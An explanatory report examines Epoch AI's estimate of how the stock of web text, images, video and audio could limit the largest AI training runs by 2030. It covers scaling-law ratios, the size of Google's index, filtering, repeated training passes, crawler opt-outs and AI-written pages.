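# Data scarcity as a limit on AI scaling to 2030: Epoch AI's estimate

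## How a stock of data becomes a limit on training compute

Data scarcity could limit artificial intelligence if developers come to need more training material than people have produced. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, most of them from the web. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues found that these collections grew by a factor of about 2.4 each year between 2010 and 2024. They put the growth of text on the web at between 0% and 10% a year.

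Researchers measure text in tokens, the pieces into which a language model splits text. In English, a token is about 0.8 of a word. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP, which is 2 followed by 25 zeros.

### The August 2024 report and its four limits

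In August 2024 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest runs would grow from around 5e25 FLOP in 2024 to about 2e29 FLOP in 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, from 2019.

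Sevilla and colleagues asked whether such a run would be technically possible, mostly setting aside whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars it would cost. They examined electric power, the supply of AI chips, data and latency. Latency matters because a model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time that grows with the model's size. This limits how large a run can be if it must finish within months.

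For each limit, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be possible by 2030, as a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Supply behind the range |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one run spread across US data centres |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | the equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip at the time |
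| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | minimum processing time per batch |

Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible, with power the first limit to bind and chips the second. The midpoint for data is roughly 2e30 FLOP, which is approximate because the report's text gives only the two ends of the range. At that midpoint, data would allow a run about ten times larger than the trend requires. The low end of the range, 6e28, is below 2e29, so under this estimate data could still bind before 2030.

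Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) later drew on these numbers to argue that compute and data will keep growing. The outlook for power has also become more certain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and efforts under way are likely enough to power runs on the scale of 10 gigawatts. Latency now looks like a tighter limit than it did, because Epoch AI's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that a three-month run becomes infeasible at about 1e31 FLOP. If that is right, runs at the top of the data range would be infeasible even with enough data.

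### From tokens to FLOP

Data translates into FLOP less directly than power and chips do, because the same text can train a small model with little compute or a large one with much more. Epoch AI set the size of the model using a result from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that a developer who doubles the size of the model should also double the data, and that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which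 had 280 billion parameters and was trained on a quarter of the data, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Researchers now call a model with this ratio of tokens to parameters Chinchilla-optimal.

The other ingredient is the cost of training. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when training works out the correction. With N parameters and D tokens, the compute C is:

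C = 6 × N × D

At 20 tokens per parameter, N equals D/20, and so:

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Training compute grows with the square of the data, because the model grows along with the dataset. Ten times the data therefore allows a hundred times the compute. Squaring also magnifies uncertainty. The two ends of the token range in the table differ by a factor of 50, and the corresponding FLOP figures by a factor of about 3,000. Summaries can easily miss this relation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the finding that data could support training runs a thousand to ten million times the size of GPT-4's, but adds that this takes "roughly ten times the data". Under the Chinchilla rule, it takes about 30 to 3,000 times as much.

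Starting from the size of Google's index, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, holds about 500 trillion tokens of text. The largest known training sets of 2024 held around 15 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, this text alone would be enough to train a model of 25 trillion parameters, which would take 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion, or 7.5e28 FLOP. This assumes that repeating data makes up for what filtering removes. Training runs that grow fourfold a year would reach that size in about five years, around 2029.

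When the largest training runs will reach the limit set by the data depends on how fast their compute grows. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a listing of its data that runs to November 2026, puts growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The largest runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if companies devote more of their chips to them. If the runs grew only 2.5 times a year from their 2024 level, they would take eight years to reach the limit.

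Epoch AI also expected the amount of text on the web to grow 50% by 2030, to 750 trillion tokens, which raises the limit to about 1.7e29 FLOP. That is close to the trend's 2e29 FLOP, even without counting images or video.

The formula also gives the amount of data needed for a given amount of compute. A run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, and one of 2e30 needs about 2.6 quadrillion. The published range for the data limit follows from the same formula. In its detailed discussion, Epoch AI estimates the stock at 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, slightly more than in its summary, which gives a range of 6e28 to 1.6e32 FLOP.

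### How firm the 20-to-1 ratio is

Everything above assumes 20 tokens per parameter. For any other ratio r, the formula becomes C = 6 × D²/r, so doubling the ratio halves the maximum training compute that a given stock of data can support.

The square relationship between data and compute has largely held up in work since 2024. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) combines a theoretical argument with a reanalysis of the Chinchilla data, and again finds that the best model size grows with the square root of compute. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives it as the rule of thumb, but the experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) put the optimum at 10 to 12, with no clear trend as compute grew. For a given stock of data, a ratio of 10 would double the limit on training compute.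 Better data may partly explain the lower ratio, since *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original study, cites evidence that higher-quality text suits a lower ratio.

The ratio also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best number of bytes per parameter stays the same across tokenizers. If a tokenizer fits twice as many bytes into each token, the best model size for a given text doesn't change, but the model processes half as many tokens, so the same text supports a training run of half the FLOP.

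The most consequential challenge comes from Meta's *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), which fitted several formulas to 404 training runs and also estimated the best ratio of tokens to parameters directly from the measurements. The direct estimates fall as compute grows, and extrapolated to 2e25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's run, they give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter. The standard Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same runs, gives about 380. So the choice of formula alone can change the data limit tenfold.

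If the decline that Videau and colleagues measured continued to 2e29 FLOP, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would be around 5 to 15, and a run of that size would need only 400 to 700 trillion tokens. Data would then be a looser limit than Epoch AI supposed. But the largest run in Videau and colleagues' grid used 4.1e21 FLOP, almost eight orders of magnitude less, so this estimate extrapolates far beyond their measurements.

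### Overtraining and sparse models

Developers often deliberately train on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. That ratio gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a company also pays each time someone uses the model, and that cost rises with the number of parameters. Training a smaller model on more tokens, known as overtraining, reduces the cost of use. Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter and the 70-billion-parameter version on 214.

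To model this choice, Villalobos and colleagues assumed a company that divides its compute between training and serving customers to maximise profit. The most profitable ratio of tokens to parameters ranged from close to Chinchilla's to around a hundred times higher, depending on how strongly demand responds to price and quality. They considered fivefold overtraining, or 100 tokens per parameter, a reasonable guess for the largest models. By the formula, this cuts the compute limit for 500 trillion tokens from 7.5e28 to 1.5e28 FLOP. In their own projection, which tracks supply and demand year by year, the limit falls by a somewhat larger factor, from about 5e28 to 6e27 FLOP, and the shortage arrives a year earlier.

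In practice, developers have trained models on more tokens per parameter than that. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) covers 257 models and finds a median of 210 tokens per parameter for conventional models with 10 to 100 billion parameters. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the median is 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

| Tokens per parameter | Basis | Largest run on 500 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Tokens needed for 2e29 FLOP |
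|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | low end of recent experiments | 1.5e29 | 580 trillion |
| 20 | Chinchilla rule | 7.5e28 | 820 trillion |
| 100 | fivefold overtraining | 1.5e28 | 1.8 quadrillion |
| 210 | median, conventional models of 10 to 100 billion parameters | 7.1e27 | 2.6 quadrillion |
| 1,640 | median, sparse models (active parameters) | 9.1e26 | 7.4 quadrillion |

At 210 tokens per parameter, a run of 2e29 FLOP would use up Epoch AI's midpoint estimate of the data stock, eliminating the tenfold margin over the trend. At 1,640 tokens per parameter, the midpoint limit would drop to about 2.4e28 FLOP, well below the trend.

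The medians in these rows show that 20 tokens per parameter is an optimum for training, and that most developers are aiming at something else. They are not forecasts, because overtraining takes the most extra compute at the largest scale, and developers have tended to do less of it with their biggest models. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and a run of about 3.8e25 FLOP, works out at about 39 tokens per parameter. A developer short of data could also choose a larger model.

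Sparse models also complicate the estimate, because only their active parameters use compute. If a model should be trained on 20 tokens per parameter, counting all its parameters, and only a tenth of them are active, then training on a given stock of data takes a tenth of the compute that a conventional model would need. Epoch AI acknowledged in a note that sparse models could exhaust the data with at least ten times less compute, but left this out of its estimate because scaling laws for them were poorly understood.

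Later research mostly supports the worry. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter, though tasks that rely on memory did better with fewer. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that greater sparsity lowers the optimal number of active parameters at every compute budget tested, which leaves more of the budget for tokens. The size of the effect is less certain. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) puts the theoretically optimal share of active parameters at 40% for a model with 30 billion parameters and 22% for one with 671 billion. With 22% active and 20 tokens per total parameter, the text-only limit would fall to about 1.7e28 FLOP, a four- to fivefold reduction instead of a tenfold one.

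### Undertraining

A developer who has used all the available data can still spend more compute by enlarging the model, which is called undertraining. Returns therefore start to fall at the data limit, but scaling can continue past it. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, one part of a model's prediction error shrinks as parameters are added, and another shrinks as data is added. When the data is fixed, extra parameters can reduce only the first part.

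Villalobos and colleagues considered a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens, which at the Chinchilla ratio corresponds to a training run of 2.7e28 FLOP. Training larger models on the same data could improve performance by as much as a further hundredfold of balanced scaling would, but it would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They estimated that this would allow three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau. In a similar calculation, Epoch AI estimated that a developer could undertrain by a factor of up to 3,000 before the gain from further scaling fell to a tenth of the gain from balanced scaling.

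Both results may be optimistic. They apply the Chinchilla formula to very lopsided combinations of model size and data, where Videau and colleagues found its largest errors. In their measurements, a larger model helped more when the data grew with it, an interaction the formula leaves out. A developer who adds parameters to a fixed stock of text would then gain less than these calculations imply.

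## Counting the text, images, video and audio on the web

Epoch AI took its count of text from a paper by its own researchers, Villalobos and colleagues. In the 2022 version, they forecast that language models would use up high-quality text before 2026 and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In the June 2024 version, they replaced the two categories with a single stock adjusted for quality, and forecast that models would use it up between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

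The forecast moved mainly because the researchers changed their minds about which text is good enough. In 2022 they counted text as high-quality only if it had passed a filter such as editing, peer review or readers' votes. They estimated the words in digitised books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion), scientific papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and public computer code (0.3 to 4.2 trillion), and assumed these would make up 30% to 50% of a good training set. That gave about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens.

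Villalobos and colleagues attribute the change to two later findings. The first is that carefully filtered web text can train better models than hand-picked collections, which raised their estimate about fivefold. The second is that models can make several passes over the same text without much loss, which raised it another two to five times. They estimate the 2024 stock at about 300 trillion effective tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Effective tokens are those left after filtering, with repeated use counted.

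The estimate of usable text rose almost thirtyfold in two years, while the count of text on indexed websites less than doubled, from about 280 trillion tokens to 510 trillion. The researchers were also less sure in 2022 than the dates they gave suggest. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, their summary of the first version, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20%, based on a poll of members of Epoch AI's team.

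### Text: the size of Google's index

Google doesn't publish a running count of the pages in its index, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number from search results. If a word appears on 1% of all web pages and a search for it returns 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They made this calculation for 100 words, from common to rare, using each word's frequency in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An article they cite puts the index at 400 billion documents, which is within that range.

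They then assumed about 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Simulating the uncertainty in each input gave a somewhat higher median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Epoch AI uses the rounded figure of 500 trillion, but the paper's adjustments for filtering and repetition reduce the stock to 300 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the larger figure allows almost three times as much training compute.

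The estimate of the index's size could be too high or too low. Google's programming interface, which the researchers used, reports about twice as many results as its search page does for the same words. Half as many pages would mean a quarter of the compute. On the other hand, about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, are in English, and if one survey is right that the true share is around 20%, the index could be up to 2.25 times larger than estimated.

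As a check, the researchers estimated how much text internet users have produced by multiplying the world's population, the share of people online and the text each user writes in a year. This gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the parts that search engines can't reach. They also estimated those parts separately. For closed platforms such as Facebook, they divided the text on each platform by its share of web traffic, which gave 760 trillion tokens on average. For messaging apps, they estimated just over 1,000 trillion. Adding the indexed web brings the total to a little over 2,000 trillion, which is the same order of magnitude as the first estimate. The agreement is only rough, because the estimates from single platforms range from 140 trillion (Reddit) to 3,000 trillion (Facebook). The researchers doubted that developers would use the private text, because doing so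 would violate users' privacy and competing companies hold the data.

The evidence on growth is even weaker. Epoch AI assumes that public text grows by about 7% a year, but the size of Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average over the past decade. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that the web had stopped growing, because the number of internet users rises by 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. They suggested that new pages may only be replacing dead ones, since most studies find that 2% to 16% of links die each year, or that Google may keep its index at a fixed size to save money. If the usable stock doesn't grow, the text-only limit in 2030 stays at 7.5e28 FLOP instead of rising to 1.7e29.

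### Images, video and audio

Epoch AI's main addition in August 2024 was multimodal data, which includes images, video and audio as well as text. People take roughly a trillion pictures a year, so Epoch AI put the stock of images at close to 10 trillion. YouTube holds an estimated 14 billion videos averaging about 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI rounded this up to 10 trillion seconds for the whole internet.

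To count images together with text, Epoch AI had to decide how many text tokens an image is worth. Its central figure comes from a system that encodes a small image as 32 tokens. Each of those tokens has 2^11 possible values and so carries 11 bits, while a typical text token has 2^16 possible values and carries 16 bits. This makes the image worth 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. The same calculation for an encoder that uses 256 tokens of 18 bits each gives about 290, the upper bound. The lower bound of 2 comes from a study in which a tiny image added about as much information to a written description as two or three more words would. Epoch AI called the whole range "an extremely rough guess".

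Epoch AI also counted each second of video as 22 tokens, although its own evidence suggests a lower figure. It estimates that people speak 2 to 13 tokens per second, and a second of compressed video takes up about a tenth of the storage of a high-resolution photograph. At 2.2 tokens per second, a tenth of Epoch's figure, all the video on the internet would add only about 22 trillion tokens.

Audio adds the least. Epoch AI estimated 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public recordings, mostly podcasts, that don't duplicate video. With good compression, each second takes under 1,500 bits, equivalent to a little under 100 text tokens, so the total is 50 to 100 trillion tokens. This rate is generous, more than four times the rate used for video, including its sound. If developers only transcribed the speech, at about 3 tokens per second, they would get 1.5 to 3 trillion tokens.

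| Medium | Epoch AI, August 2024 (tokens) | Villalobos and colleagues, June 2024 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 500 trillion | 510 trillion |
| Images | 220 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Video | 220 trillion | 1,350 trillion |
| Audio | 50 to 100 trillion | not counted |

The sixfold gap for video comes almost entirely from one statistic, YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic. In June, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that YouTube also holds about 7% of all video, and scaled up YouTube's stock to estimate the total. In August, Epoch AI cited the same 7% as a sign that little video exists elsewhere. Neither inference is strong, because traffic depends on how often people watch videos and is a poor measure of how many exist. The June paper also miscalculates YouTube's stock. Its stated inputs (1 trillion seconds uploaded a year, for ten years, at 30 tokens each) give 300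 trillion tokens, not the 100 trillion it reports. Correcting this error would raise the estimate for all video to about 4.3 quadrillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues judged that images and video would not meaningfully change their results, even though their count was larger than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI wrote that visual data would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone would, but its own figures don't support that. Adding 440 trillion visual tokens to 500 trillion text tokens multiplies the data by 1.9 and the compute by about 3.5, and adding audio raises the compute multiple only to about 4. A tenfold increase in compute requires slightly more than three times the data. Epoch AI's summary describes multimodal data as "plausibly tripling" the supply, but its central counts fall well short of that.

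Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large change. If compute grows fourfold a year, the data needed doubles every year. Epoch AI's 440 trillion visual tokens would then delay the limit by about eleven months, and the June paper's 1,650 trillion by about two years. A forecaster asking when text will run out can reasonably call these delays small, even though the extra tokens would make the largest possible training run several times larger.

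If models trained on every counted token, images and video would make up nearly half of their data. In the multimodal models that Epoch AI surveyed, images made up 10% to 40%. It is uncertain how much the added images and video would improve a model's handling of language. But people can produce more video far more easily than more text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the camera sensors manufactured in 2020, if all of them recorded continuously, would generate in a year about 1,000 times the existing stock of video.

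### From the counts to a range

Epoch AI combined these estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the resulting training run. For each input, the researchers fitted a distribution to the low, middle and high values they had chosen (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles). They assumed that the stocks of text, images and video are correlated, with a coefficient of 0.7, because a web that holds more of one medium than expected probably holds more of the others. This correlation widens the range of results because high values tend to occur together, as do low ones.

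To show how the top of the range could come about, Epoch AI worked through an illustration with high values throughout:

- The indexed web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text.
- There are 40 trillion images and seconds of video, worth 100 tokens each, which adds 4 quadrillion.
- The total of 6 quadrillion doubles to 12 quadrillion by 2030.
- Filtering removes 80%, leaving 2.4 quadrillion.
- Models make 10 passes over what is left, for 24 quadrillion effective tokens.

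Epoch AI rounds this total of 24 quadrillion tokens to about 20 quadrillion. Visual data matters much more here than in the central estimate. Without it, the same steps give 8 quadrillion tokens, enough for a largest training run of about 1.9e31 FLOP. That is a ninth of the 1.7e32 FLOP that 24 quadrillion tokens would support.

The 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens in Epoch AI's summary would support training runs of 4.8e28 to 1.2e32 FLOP, which is lower than the 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP that Epoch published.

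The discrepancy is larger in the middle of the range. Epoch AI's central values for text, images and video add up to 940 trillion tokens. Adding 50% for growth by 2030 gives 1.4 quadrillion, enough for a run of about 6e29 FLOP. That is three times what the trend requires, whereas the midpoint of the simulated range is ten times what the trend requires. Lopsided inputs probably account for much of the gap. An image might be worth 13 times the central value of 22 tokens, in which case visual data makes up most of the total, but if it is worth only 2 tokens, the total still includes all the text. Averaged over many draws, this pushes the simulated total above the sum of the central values. Much of the margin at the midpoint therefore depends on the chance that images and video are worth far more than Epoch AI's best guess.

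### What developers may use

All these counts include data that its owners don't want AI companies to have. Epoch AI expected copyright to reduce the volume of training data only slightly. It argued that individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work, and that large publishers could sell licences, as *The Atlantic* and *TIME* had already done with OpenAI. But it expected restrictions to fall more heavily on books and reputable news outlets, and so to affect the quality of the data more than the volume.

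Later measurements of crawler blocking mostly support this. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they want to keep out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's crawler in August and September 2025, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's.

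Ordinary sites block much less. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Germany and four central European countries in October 2026. The share that had opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures are somewhat too low because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which misses many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, which doesn't have this problem, the rate was 4.3%.

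The sites that opt out tend to be the more valuable ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in May 2025, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system of web licences, cites a similar contrast within AI training sets. By April 2024, restrictions covered just over 5% of all tokens in these sets, but more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained domains.

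Opt-outs have a modest effect on the compute limit. Losing 5% of the tokens lowers it by about 10%, and losing 25% lowers it by 44%, which is small compared with the estimate's range of more than three orders of magnitude. Many opt-outs are also partial. Among the sites in Lawenda's survey that block crawlers by name, 20% to 42%, depending on the country, block only one company's crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found news outlets that block every popular AI crawler except that of a company with a licence, so the available stock differs between developers.

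Blocking could still spread quickly, because website platforms and hosting companies often make the decision for site owners. In the Czech Republic, Lawenda traced 78% of opt-outs to these companies' default settings. When a company turns the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites have it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners have to turn it on themselves. A few large platforms could therefore withdraw a lot of text by changing a default. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such opt-outs.

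### Pages written by AI

Epoch AI set out to count text written by people, but a growing part of the web is written with AI. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl had collected between 2019 and August 2026, and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. By the end of that period, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before.

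Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages with a single detector. According to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*, about 10% of the pages sampled in July 2026 showed signs of AI, as did 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch. Visokay and colleagues point out that Pew did not correct for the detector's mistakes. The share is higher among new articles but has stopped rising. The marketing agency Graphite classed 49.6% of new articles as mainly AI-generated in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later.

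AI-generated text affects the growth that Epoch AI expected more than the existing stock. If half of the text added by 2030 comes from AI, human text grows by 25% instead of 50%, and the text-only limit reaches 1.2e29 FLOP instead of 1.7e29. The share of pages free of AI text is falling by about 11% a year, based on figures from Visokay and colleagues, while Epoch AI expects the web to grow by 7% a year, so the number of such pages may already be shrinking.

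Developers can partly protect themselves from this by continuing to use copies of the web from before 2022. AI text has also spread most slowly on the sites that others link to most, including Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on these sites contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals.

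## What training experiments say a counted token is worth

Epoch AI's central estimate treats the 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web as if a developer could train on each once, at full value. Epoch AI assumed that filtering out poor text shrinks the stock fivefold and that repeated training passes enlarge it fivefold, so the two corrections cancel.

Both factors are uncertain, and because compute grows with the square of the data, a twofold error in either one changes the limit fourfold. If filtering cut the data by a factor of ten, text alone would support a training run of only 1.9e28 FLOP instead of 7.5e28. If it cut the data by a factor of 2.5, the limit would be 3e29 FLOP, more than the trend requires.

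### How much of the web survives filtering

The estimate of a fivefold loss comes from experiments from 2023. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a collection made entirely from Common Crawl. In tests with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on 27 and 60 billion tokens, filtering the pages and removing duplicates each improved the results significantly. Models trained on the finished collection matched OpenAI's GPT-3 series without the hand-picked sources that other developers relied on.

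Villalobos and colleagues report that the filtering step removed about 30% of the text. They combined this with a stricter result from Marion and colleagues (2023), who started with a crawl that standard methods had already cut to 20% of its original size. Marion and colleagues got their best model by discarding half of that text based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. This left 10% of the original, and adding the rest seemed to bring no benefit over repeating the best 10%. Villalobos and colleagues concluded, with 95% confidence, that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss. The geometric mean of 10% and 40% is 20%, which matches Epoch AI's factor of five. FineWeb, a later public collection, kept about 15%.

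The range is more a judgement than a measurement, because the percentages have different bases. The 30% is the share lost in a single step, while the 10% is the share of a raw crawl left after all the steps.

These filters also remove good text in other languages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that a filter for English alone kept 28% of a Common Crawl sample, while a full set of filters modelled on RefinedWeb kept 13%. So nearly half of the text that passed the language filter also passed the others. If the same held for other languages, a developer training on all of them could keep about 46% of the crawl. That would raise the compute limit about fivefold compared with keeping 20%.

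Duplicates, by contrast, lower the estimate. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, examined DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public collection. They found that when the method used to build it was applied to a small part of Common Crawl, 33% of the resulting documents were near-duplicates, compared with 83% when it was applied to 20 times as many crawl files. If the filtered collection grew in proportion to the number of files, 20 times the files yielded only about five times as much distinct text. Epoch AI describes its 500 trillion tokens as a count after deduplication, but its calculation multiplies pages by bytes per page and has no step that removes near-duplicate text.

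### Whether strict filtering pays when data is short

Researchers developed most filters when they had far more text than they could train on, and strict filtering works well under those conditions. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a model trained on the top 1% of pages, as ranked by a quality classifier, scored 53.8%. A model trained on the classifier's high-quality reference text scored 50.1%, even though there was enough of that text to avoid repetition. But DCLM-Baseline keeps only 2.1% of the crawl by Mohri and colleagues' count, and at that rate the compute limit would be about 90 times lower than if 20% were kept.

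A developer can make up for strict filtering by repeating the data that is left. Fang and colleagues compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over the RefinedWeb-style collection it was filtered from, which was ten times larger, using the same total number of training tokens. Ten passes over the smaller collection gave better average results on 22 tasks at several compute budgets, up to a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens. This result supports Epoch AI's assumption that the effects of filtering and repetition roughly cancel.

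The result depended on stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes it harder for the model to memorise its data. It also depended on the number of passes made over the larger collection. A developer short of data could repeat that collection too, and Fang and colleagues expected that this would probably work better once data became much scarcer than compute.

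Mohri and colleagues tested that situation. They took random samples of Common Crawl, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them for as many passes as helped. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. Models trained on filtered text did better when compute was limited, but with at least 330 million parameters and enough training, the unfiltered text gave a lower prediction error than any filtered version. Adding documents with their words in random order also improved a model of 330 million parameters at every mixing ratio except the highest, probably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still occurred together.

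The compute needed before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text rises steeply with the size of the collection. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the smallest sample before the unfiltered text outperformed the RefinedWeb-style version, and about ten passes over the largest. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the crossover for a 240-trillion-token crawl would come near 1e30 FLOP.

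That is five times the size of the training run the trend reaches in 2030, so filtering would still help in that run. But it is below 2e30, Epoch AI's midpoint for the data limit. On this estimate, a developer close to that limit would do better to keep everything, and a fivefold penalty for filtering would be too large. Some penalty would remain, because the experiments show only that poor text adds something, not that it is worth as much as good text. The estimate also extrapolates to 24,000 times as much data as the experiments used, and their samples contained few duplicates and little text written by AI.

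### What repeated passes are worth

Epoch AI's other factor, the fivefold gain from repetition, is based on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. In some experiments they held compute fixed and reduced the amount of distinct text, so that models had to make more passes to reach the same total. Models that made up to four passes did almost as well as models trained on all-new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a prediction error only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

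To describe what happens beyond four passes, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the repeats gives a formula for the effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

effective data = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats, one less than the number of passes. The constant R\* sets how quickly repeats lose value. Fitting the formula to 182 training runs gave R\* = 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. For ten passes, R is 9, and the effective data is 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−9/15.4)) = 7.8 times U.

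| Passes | Equivalent passes over fresh text | Increase in the compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.9 times |
| 4 | 3.7 | 14 times |
| 10 | 7.8 | 61 times |
| 16 | 10.6 | 112 times |
| 40 | 15.2 | 230 times |
| No limit | 16.4 | 269 times |

Villalobos and colleagues took from this work a possible gain of three to fifteen times, then lowered the upper end to five. Under the formula, a fifteenfold gain requires about 38 passes over the data, while developers at the time typically made between one and four. A fivefold gain requires between five and six passes, and ten would give considerably more, so the cap is cautious if the formula is right.

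Epoch AI's high-end illustration, by contrast, overstates the data supply because it counts ten passes at full value. Applying the formula's discount reduces its 24 quadrillion effective tokens to about 19 quadrillion, and the corresponding training run from 1.7e32 to 1.1e32 FLOP. This correction is small compared with the width of the range.

A larger problem is that, in the formula, extra passes over the data add less and less but never make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw models get worse after too many passes, but removed those runs before fitting the formula because they expected that suitable training settings could prevent the damage.

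### Newer measurements of repetition

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text without assuming a formula. For each model size, they trained models for one pass on different amounts of fresh text, then found the amount that gave the same prediction error as a run that repeated text. Their main experiments used models of 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes.

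A second pass over the same text was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, which agrees with the earlier work. After that, the value of repeats fell faster than the 2023 formula predicts. At up to 20 training tokens per parameter, repeats were worth on average half as much as fresh text once training reached four to five passes. Five passes were therefore worth about as much as one pass over three times as much fresh text, while the formula predicts 4.5 times as much.

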